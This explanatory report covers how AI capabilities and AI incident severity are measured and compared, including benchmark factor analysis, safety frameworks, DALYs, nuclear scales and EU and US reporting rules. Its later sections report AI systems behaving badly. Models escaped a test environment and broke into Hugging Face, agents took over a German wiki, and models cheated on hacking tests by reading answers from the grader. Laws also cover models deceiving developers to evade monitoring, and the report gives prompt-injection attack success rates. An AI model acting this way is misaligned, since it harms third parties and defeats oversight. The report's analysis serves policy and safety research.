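Researchers disagree about how many more factors there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2023 study of 29 models that found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These were far from independent, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. According to Zhu, another group found eight factors in 60 models, using a more generous rule for which to keep. The answer also depends on the tests, because factor analysis cannot find an ability that none of them requires. The *ADELE technical blog*, on a project to map what AI tests measure, attributes some of the conflicting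 results to sets of tests that do not cover enough of the relevant abilities.

A single capability number can leave out abilities that matter for safety. Of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, two test hacking directly, and none tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The index may still predict that ability, because models with more general knowledge tend to know more biology.

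### The case for one number

The best argument for a single number is that it predicts well. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid work, hid each in turn, and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks in the study. A simple average explained 77 percent of the variation, while three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it disappeared with methods based on decision trees. A company choosing a model for general office work would lose little by looking only at the average.

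Some of that agreement arises because newer models are usually better at everything, so a table that mixes old and new models makes all abilities seem to move together. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The sample was too small to show that the drop was real, but a real drop would matter because buyers and safety evaluators usually have to compare models of the same age.

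Two benchmarks can also have a correlation that sounds high and still rank many pairs of models in opposite orders. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation rank about a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. At 0.79, the median within a category, the share is still about one in five.

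Whether a single number will continue to work depends on why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes a "deep" possibility, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves everything. It also describes a "contingent" one, in which separate abilities rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

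Whether a model's skills all depend on one general ability matters for regulation. If they do, a model with a high general score is probably also good at whatever a regulator fears. If the skills are separate, a developer could raise one dangerous skill without changing the general score much, or hold that skill down while the general score rises.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose tests of cyberattack skill and of biology each give a score out of 100, and a regulator requires extra safeguards at 80 for cyberattack and at 65 for biology.

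| | Cyberattack | Biology | Average | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | Cyberattack |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 | Biology |
| Model C | 75 | 64 | 69.5 | None |

Models A and B have the same average, although each crosses a different threshold. Changing the weights can put either model ahead. If cyberattack counts for 60 percent of the total, A scores 70 and B scores 64. If it counts for 40 percent, A scores 60 and B scores 66.

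An equally weighted average depends on the scale used to mark each test, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If the examiners marked biology out of 50 instead of 100, A's average would be 55 and B's 47.5, though neither model's knowledge of biology would have changed.

Model C has the highest average of the three and crosses neither line. A regulator might hope to find weights that put A and B above C. With a weight of *w* on cyberattack and 1 − *w* on biology, the scores are

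A: 40 + 50*w*

B: 70 − 10*w*

C: 64 + 11*w*

Model A scores higher than model C only if the weight *w* is more than 0.62, and model B scores higher than C only if *w* is less than 0.29. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a limit on any weighted average would either miss A or B, which need safeguards, or include C, which does not.

If one model is better than another at everything, any set of positive weights ranks it higher. But if each model is better at something, the scores alone do not rank them, and a single number can do so only because someone has decided how much each ability counts. The same problem arises with explosives when one produces more pressure and another produces more impulse.

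A regulator could combine the scores into a single number that identifies A and B by dividing each of a model's scores by the line for that score and keeping the larger result. A gets 90 / 80, or 1.13, B gets 70 / 65, or 1.08, and C gets 64 / 65, or 0.98. Any model that reaches 1 needs safeguards. This works only because the calculation already includes both lines. The result also doesn't show which safeguards the model needs, so the regulator would have to go back to the separate scores.

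### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot showed that a developer can deliberately reduce one ability, though only by a limited amount. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that while preparing the model of that name, whose parameters anyone would be able to download, Moonshot noticed that its ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as training continued. The company traced the increase to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

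Moonshot then compared versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

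The number of failures doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But the cuts took away only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 0.17

Most of the new skill therefore remained after the material that seemed most relevant to it was removed. This fits the idea that hacking depends largely on general coding ability, which would support the "deep" view, but the filter may also have missed some useful security material. Maier finds the comparison valuable but notes that outsiders can't check the results of Moonshot's internal test.

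The model's general scores rose. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives these results from Artificial Analysis:

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro as released |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 44 | 55 |
| Cyber index | 41 | 64 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

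Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports "consistent gains in every domain", but the physics score rose by 2 points and the coding score by 54. These scores compare the released model with its predecessor, not with the version that kept the hacking material, so they do not show whether removing that material reduced the model's general ability.

A reader of the general index would not have noticed the cuts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests that make up the index, and none of them is a dedicated hacking test. Even if Moonshot's test had been one of ten equally weighted tests, a 9.5-point drop on it would have lowered the average by less than one point.

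Like scores on Epoch AI's index, these can change over time. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the older model 57 and the new model 55. The October comparison gives the older model 44, presumably because the company had changed the tests in between.

Kimi K3 had already shown how far hacking and general ability can diverge. Its July index score was comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. That same month, British and American government institutes tested it in a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder, so the difference in steps probably understates the gap in skill. But the leading models may have been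 stronger overall than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which would explain part of the gap.

Even "hacking" may be too broad a skill for one score. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of tasks, more than the released Kimi. On Artificial Analysis's cyber index, Kimi scored 64 and a version of V4.1-Flash scored 57. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, so a law that set a single limit on cyberattack skill would have to name the test.

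### Thresholds by field

AI companies' safety policies avoid some of these problems by setting thresholds for separate kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists areas that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, such as replicating without human help and underperforming on purpose.

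Separate thresholds let a company match its precautions to the kind of danger a model poses, which it could not do from a single score. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology and chemistry requires tighter security and, if OpenAI releases the model, safeguards against misuse. Only the cyberattack category also triggers safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

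In August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based the warning on coding and cybersecurity tests and on expert judgment. Concern about this one field was enough, so OpenAI did not need to decide how capable Astra was overall.

Anthropic's early policies also tied required precautions to levels of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put the precautions in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), emphasizes regular risk reports and outside review of them.

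Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate thresholds too. In their 2025 versions, the three companies worded their first main threshold for biological weapons as follows, in paraphrase:

| | Who receives the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining such weapons, and deploying them |
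| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, in a set of reference scenarios |

OpenAI measures the help a model gives against what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise each time a better model becomes available to the public. But evaluators still have to judge how much extra help is "meaningful".

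The three thresholds cover much the same danger, but a model could cross one without crossing another. A model that taught a novice to produce a known toxin but gave no useful help with spreading it could reach OpenAI's threshold and fall short of Anthropic's. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's would depend on how much harm evaluators expected to follow.

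## Can the severity of AI harm be expressed in one unit?

Deaths, illness and financial losses can share one unit, but only after someone has decided how much illness or money is as bad as a death. Health economists, safety regulators and nuclear engineers have done this for the harms they deal with, but there is no agreed way to do it for AI. Governments and researchers instead sort AI incidents into severity levels or set separate thresholds for deaths and financial losses, and some of the most worrying incidents don't fit either system.

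### Years of healthy life

Health economists measure illness and early death in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. For a group of people,

DALYs = deaths × years of life each person lost + people ill × years of illness × weight

The weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how much longer the people who died would have lived, how many other people fell ill, and how severe and how long their illnesses were.

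The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures death and illness worldwide, uses surveys to give each health problem a weight. Researchers describe two imaginary people with different health problems, ask which is healthier, and calculate the weights from thousands of answers. Moderate anxiety has a weight of 0.133 and severe depression 0.658, so a year of severe depression counts the same as losing about eight months of life.

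These numbers depend on whom the researchers ask and what they ask. In the study's early versions, health professionals set the weights by making trade-offs between groups of patients, and blindness had a weight of about 0.6. After the study switched to public surveys, the same condition had a weight of about 0.2. The early versions also gave a year of a young adult's life more weight than a year of a small child's, and discounted future years by 3 percent. The study dropped both rules in 2010.

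Suppose that AI incident A kills 10 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. Incident B kills nobody, but distresses 20,000 people for three months, with a weight of 0.1. Then

A: 10 × 40 = 400 DALYs

B: 20,000 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 500 DALYs

Incident A is worse than B if we count deaths, but not if we count DALYs. The DALY ranking is fragile, because B stays ahead only if the disability weight for its victims' distress is above 0.08. B comes to 150 DALYs if the distress is like mild anxiety, which has a weight of 0.03, and 665 if it is like moderate anxiety. The old 3 percent discount would cut A to about 230 DALYs and leave B almost unchanged.

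Many people would say that A is worse whatever the weight, because each victim of A loses 40 years, while each victim of B loses the equivalent of about nine days of healthy life. The DALY counts only the total loss, regardless of how it is divided among people. Someone who thinks that no amount of temporary distress can outweigh a death has to reject adding up losses this way, however accurately surveys measure the weight.

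### The price of a small risk

Regulators who compare deaths with costs often use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the change would save one of them, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Much of the evidence comes from wages, since employers have to pay more for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million in 2023.

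At that value, the deaths in incident A count as $132 million. Incident B is equally bad if each of its victims would have paid $6,600 to avoid three months of distress. A dollar figure can also include damage to property, which DALYs leave out.

The method assumes that people understand small risks and have a real choice about them. Its results also depend on income, because people who earn more pay more for safety. A regulator who used local wages would therefore value a death in a rich country several times as highly as one in a poor country. American agencies avoid this within the United States by using the same value for rich and poor. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried a value 37 percent lower for people over 70 in some analyses, but dropped it after public protest.

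### Iodine and methane

The nuclear industry has a unit that looks more like the ton of TNT. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades events from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. To grade a large release into the air, analysts convert it into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same radiation dose. They multiply the activity of each substance by a factor (1 for iodine-131, 40 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for plutonium-239) and add the results.

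After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator estimated that the reactors had released 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) The total was

130,000 + 6,100 × 40 ≈ 370,000 terabecquerels

Fukushima released about 21 times as much iodine as caesium, but the caesium made up two-thirds of the weighted total. A second Japanese body estimated the total at 630,000 terabecquerels. Both estimates put the accident at Level 7, which begins at several tens of thousands. Broad levels reduce the effect of errors, as the cube root does for blast distances, but they also hide real differences. Chernobyl is also at Level 7, although it released about 5.2 million terabecquerels by the same measure, 14 times the lower Fukushima estimate.

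The factor of 40 depends on physics and on the period chosen for adding up the dose from contaminated ground. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days and caesium-137 in 30 years, so a longer period gives caesium more weight. INES adds up the dose over 50 years.

Climate policy involves the same choice. Analysts convert amounts of other greenhouse gases into the tonnes of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a chosen period. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but lasts only about 12 years in the air. According to the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a tonne of methane from fossil fuels is equivalent to 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 29.8 tonnes over 100 years.

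A gas well that leaks one tonne of methane does more harm over 20 years than a factory that emits 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but less over 100 years. Scientists can measure how much heat each gas traps, but not how much the climate of 2120 should matter to people alive now. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report methane with a 100-year factor of 28, which makes their totals comparable without settling that question.

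The iodine and carbon dioxide equivalents work because each compares substances that cause harm through the same physical process. Iodine and caesium both expose people to radiation, and methane and carbon dioxide both trap heat. AI incidents share no such process. A faked recording of a candidate and a fault in a hospital's software have no measurable physical quantity in common, so a conversion factor between them would depend almost entirely on judgement, like the weights in the DALY.

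### Incident levels

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) grades AI harm with words. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A "serious" incident involves more severe forms of the same harms, and a "disaster" disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope. An event that could plausibly have led to an incident is a "hazard". These terms rank events within each kind of harm, but they don't determine how much property damage is as serious as one death.

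The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* later set out a form with 29 criteria for describing incidents. According to its abstract, the form is a global benchmark that lets countries tailor their responses to their own laws. Two countries could fill in the same form and still disagree about whether an incident was serious.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which has no directly observable material effect. CSET warns that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm. It left severity and spread for future versions of its framework. Its annotators classified nearly 300 incidents between 2022 and 2024, then stopped. In 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident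 databases in critical digital infrastructure* proposed adding a severity field, on the grounds that existing databases lacked the detail and structure for consistent analysis.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade the severity of incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the categories come from CSET's work, and the project added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation.

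It is tempting to add up the 13 ratings, but the sum depends on how far apart the levels are. Suppose incident X is catastrophic in one category and negligible in the other twelve, while incident Y is at the middle level in five categories and negligible in eight. If the levels count as 1 to 5, then

X: 5 + 12 × 1 = 17

Y: 5 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 23

and Y is worse. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, as INES intends, the levels count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. X then scores 10,012 and Y only 508. The adding also assumes that a catastrophic loss of privacy is as bad as a catastrophic physical injury, which is a conversion factor of 1 that nobody has defended.

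### Do raters agree?

MIT reports that its language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and says an article with the details is forthcoming. This is encouraging evidence that a model can do the rating, but it doesn't show that the ratings are precise. If two experts often disagree, a model that performs as well as an expert will often be wrong too.

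A high rate of agreement can also be misleading, because "negligible" includes every incident with no reported harm of that type. Suppose two raters grade harm to privacy, and each calls 80 percent of incidents negligible. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree on whether the harm was negligible in

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68 percent of cases. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

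kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 84 percent of incidents, and 68 percent agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement over chance. For a severity scale, the most useful figure would be the raters' agreement on incidents that at least one of them considered serious.

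Agreement between raters would not prove that the reports were true, because two raters can read the same mistaken news story and give it the same score. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and does not rule on every factual claim. MIT advises treating patterns in its own data as indicative.

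### "Serious incidents" in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Incident A qualifies because it caused deaths, but Incident B qualifies only if three months of distress counts as serious harm to health. The definition sets no minimum for the number of people affected or the amount of damage.

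Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, adds deadlines for the first report:

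| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines make more sense as a guide to how soon the authorities might need to act than as a severity scale, because a power cut has a shorter deadline than a death. A regulator may be able to stop an attack on a power grid from spreading, while a few days' delay in reporting a death may make less difference.

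Article 73 creates a similar duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives its deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU has since postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for one large group of systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date of August 2026, but it may apply to few systems before the postponed rules take effect.

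### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The American state laws do use numbers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (These are the laws that apply above 10²⁶ FLOP.) Dividing one figure by the other gives

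$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per person

Earlier versions of two of the laws counted $10 million in property damage as much as one victim. The California Assembly's analysis of a draft of SB 53 gives a threshold of more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives 100 people for the New York bill. Both drafts put the property damage threshold at $1 billion. Legislators later halved the number of people but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the ratio to $20 million per person. The Department of Transportation's $13.2 million lies between the two ratios.

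The thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage make a poor conversion factor, and nobody seems to have intended them as one. A serious injury counts as much as a death. Casualties and property damage are also not added together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both thresholds, although it reaches 80 percent of one and 90 percent of the other.

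The definition also depends on how the harm comes about. The model must give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model gave a hospital bad advice and 60 patients died, the incident would probably not count, because it fits none of these descriptions.

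Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from such a catastrophe and three other kinds of event. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts even a single death or bodily injury if it results from a loss of control over the model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its parameters. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's list is the same.

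The 10 deaths in incident A would be reportable in both states if they resulted from a loss of control, but in neither if a criminal had used the model to plan an attack, because 10 is below the threshold of 50. This distinction is a reasonable way to set priorities, because a loss of control that injures one person may be a sign of worse to come. But it would be a very strange measure of severity, since the number of deaths is the same in both cases.

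Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The forms required in California and New York must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. They need not include the number of people harmed or a severity score. New York's office may consider an incident's severity when deciding whether to pass a report to other agencies, but the law does not define severity. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, lists how to sort information about incidents among the choices California still has to make.

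Such definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies have to report still had no settled definition.

### Near misses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the breach to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents like it may not be.

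In a later case, OpenAI filed a report with the EU about AI agents that had taken over a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had shown any measurable harm, and that the code of practice has no obvious deadline for a model that merely behaves in ways nobody intended. Such an event scores about zero in DALYs or dollars, however alarming it is.

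One way to grade a near miss is by expected harm:

expected harm = probability that it could have gone further × harm if it had

If an incident had a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, the expected harm is 10 deaths, the same as in incident A. But nobody can estimate that chance well for an event that has never happened. The expected harm would be one death if the chance was really 0.1 percent, and 100 deaths if it was 10 percent.

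INES grades near misses by how many layers of protection were left, which avoids estimating the probability. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. No radiation escaped, but the event was rated Level 3, the highest level for a near miss. AI laboratories could count failed safeguards in the same way. The models in the Hugging Face case got out of their test environment and past another company's defences before Hugging Face detected them. But the counts would be comparable only if laboratories agreed on what safeguards a model should have, as nuclear engineers largely have for reactors.

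*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting systems in nine cases from safety-critical industries. It separates the type of incident from the level of risk materialization, meaning how far a danger has turned into actual harm. A laboratory's report could similarly give one grade for the harm that occurred and another for how close the event came to causing worse harm.

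### Rights and institutions

Suppose software rejects 5,000 people for housing because of their ethnicity. Some may become ill or lose money, and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) or dollars can measure those effects. But most people think the discrimination is wrong even if every victim soon finds an equally good home. Courts put a price on such wrongs when they award compensation, but the awards differ between countries and partly reflect what the law allows.

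Harm to institutions is harder still to convert, since it may have no identifiable victims. If faked recordings lead voters to distrust real ones, the harm to the country may be large even though each voter loses only a little. Researchers can't weight this harm by asking people who is healthier. They could ask how many deaths would be as bad as a rigged election, but the answers would probably vary with the respondents' politics and with who had won.

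A scale can still rank these harms against each other. A faked recording that reaches a thousand people is less serious than one that reaches ten million just before a vote. MIT's separate ratings preserve that information, which a single total would lose.

### Who or what caused the harm?

The AI Incident Database shows 100 incidents from an early round of CSET annotation, of which 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Any severity score for those 44 would depend on how the rater resolved the uncertainty. In a later version, annotators could answer "maybe" when they were unsure whether the technology's behaviour had led to the harm.

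ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization, notes that the EU's code requires developers to report a serious disruption of infrastructure if they reasonably suspect that their model caused it. This is sensible for a warning system, but it means that early reports will include some harms that AI did not cause.

Sometimes even a full investigation can't determine the cause of an individual case. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 users of a chatbot develop a certain illness, compared with 4 in 1,000 similar people who don't use it. If the chatbot causes the difference, it is responsible for

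(5 − 4) / 5 = 20 percent

of the cases among its users. With 10 million users, that is 10,000 people. But nobody can tell which 10,000 of the 50,000 sick users they are, so there may be no single event to report. MIT's scale rates individual incidents and, as the project acknowledges, misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. Public health researchers handle harms like these with population statistics, which laboratories' incident reports can't replace.

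### Harm that has not finished

A severity score also depends on when someone calculates it. If the distress in incident B turned out to last six months instead of three, its total would double to 1,000 DALYs. If thieves copied a model's parameters, the harm might be zero on the first day and enormous over ten years. As with methane, the result depends on the period the analyst counts, but for AI the analyst has no physical law for predicting what will happen during that period.

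INES allows for this by letting authorities revise their ratings. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident at Level 4, then raised it to Level 5 six days later and to Level 7 a month after the accident began. A comparison using the first rating would have understated the accident's severity by three levels, or a factor of about a thousand.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code also requires developers that sign it to update their reports every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to submit a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York allow developers to amend their first report but do not require them to, so a report from the first few days could remain the only one.

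## What besides the unit keeps reports from being comparable?

Two laboratories that report in the same unit may have tested their models under different conditions, or counted incidents over very different amounts of use. Some of what they report is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Any of these can reverse a ranking.

### Attempts, instructions and settings

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. If it has the same chance *p* of succeeding every time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

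chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 30 percent chance of solving each task would score 83 percent if the tester allowed five attempts and counted the best. But a model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others would score 30 percent however many attempts it got. Without the success rate on each task, a reader can't convert a one-attempt score into a five-attempt score.

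The same problem affects tests of safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a success rate of 94.3 percent over 15 attempts for attacks on an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attackers hid instructions in material that the model had to read. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, gives a rate of 11.4 percent per attempt for the same model in a contest with human attackers. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 84 percent of the time, which is much closer to Faisal's figure.

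Time limits and tools also affect scores. A model that needs three hours for a task fails it if the limit is two, and a model that can run its own code can fix mistakes that it would otherwise submit.

Even the wording of the instructions can change a result severalfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models and 23 hacking tasks, in which some models looked up published solutions or read the answers from the testing system. Under ordinary instructions, the rate of cheating was 33.0 percent. It fell to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more under those instructions.

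A laboratory may not be able to test its competitors' models under the same conditions as its own. Kaplan published a comparison with Anthropic's models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by only 3 index points, which on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 is the difference between scoring 50 percent and 57 percent. Better tools or more computation per answer could plausibly account for the whole lead, so it is weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is the more capable model. Anthropic could make the comparison fairer by also publishing its own models' scores at public settings.

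### Who answered the question?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that screen each request for dangerous subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, these subjects were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Testers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, and could either pass the question to Opus 4.8 or mark it as a failure.

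Suppose Fable 5 refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 56 of the other 60 right. If refusals count as failures, it scores 56 percent. If the tester leaves them out, it scores 93 percent. If Opus 4.8 answers the 40 refused questions and gets 37 right, the combined score is also 93 percent, but more than a third of the correct answers come from Opus 4.8.

The real results varied about as much:

| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Under another rule |
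|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a mixture of professional tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% if refusals are failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56% if refusals are failures, 94th place |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone |

The scoring rule hardly affected the Vals Index, because few of its questions touched on the forbidden subjects. On the science test, the same model could rank second or 94th, depending on the rule. On the long tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead under both rules.

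Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first in its index with a score of 64.9, which included Opus 4.8's answers on about 8 percent of the tasks. If Opus 4.8 got 60 percent of those tasks right, marking them all as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 5 points, more than its lead over Opus 4.8.

The testers of Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 had refused about 35 percent of tasks, and that the pass rate was 17.6 percent where Opus 4.8 had stepped in. Weighting the two pass rates by those shares gives

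0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0

rather than the published 22.0, so the figures probably don't all cover the same tasks. An outsider has no way to tell which tasks are missing from which figure.

The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer gets the combined system, so the combined score is the useful one, although Anthropic can change that score at any time by adjusting its classifiers, without retraining the model. A government that worries about stolen models, or about users who get past the classifiers, needs to know what the model can do without them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, reports tests of this kind in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and warns that the results do not describe the models as the public can use them.

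A lab's terms of use can prevent a test altogether. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a secret set of visual puzzles, decided not to run its official test on those terms.

### Nineteen cases out of how many?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs.) A competitor that had published five cases might have better models, or it might have fewer users, weaker monitoring or a stricter rule about what to publish. These quantities are related as follows:

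published cases = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share detected × share published

Take two imaginary laboratories:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 20 | 5 |
| Tasks its agents carried out | 100 million | 10 million |
| Share of cases it detects | 50% | 10% |
| Share of detected cases it publishes | 10% | 20% |
| Actual cases | 400 | 250 |
| Actual cases per million tasks | 4 | 25 |

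Laboratory A has published four times as many cases as Laboratory B, but its agents misbehave less than a sixth as often. Dividing the published cases by the number of tasks would show part of this difference, since A has 0.2 per million and B has 0.5. The rest depends on how many cases each laboratory detects and publishes. If A improved its monitoring until it caught everything, it would publish 40 cases without any change in its agents' behaviour. A regulator that ranked laboratories by their counts would give them a reason to look less carefully, much as a limit on loss would give them a reason to report a higher loss.

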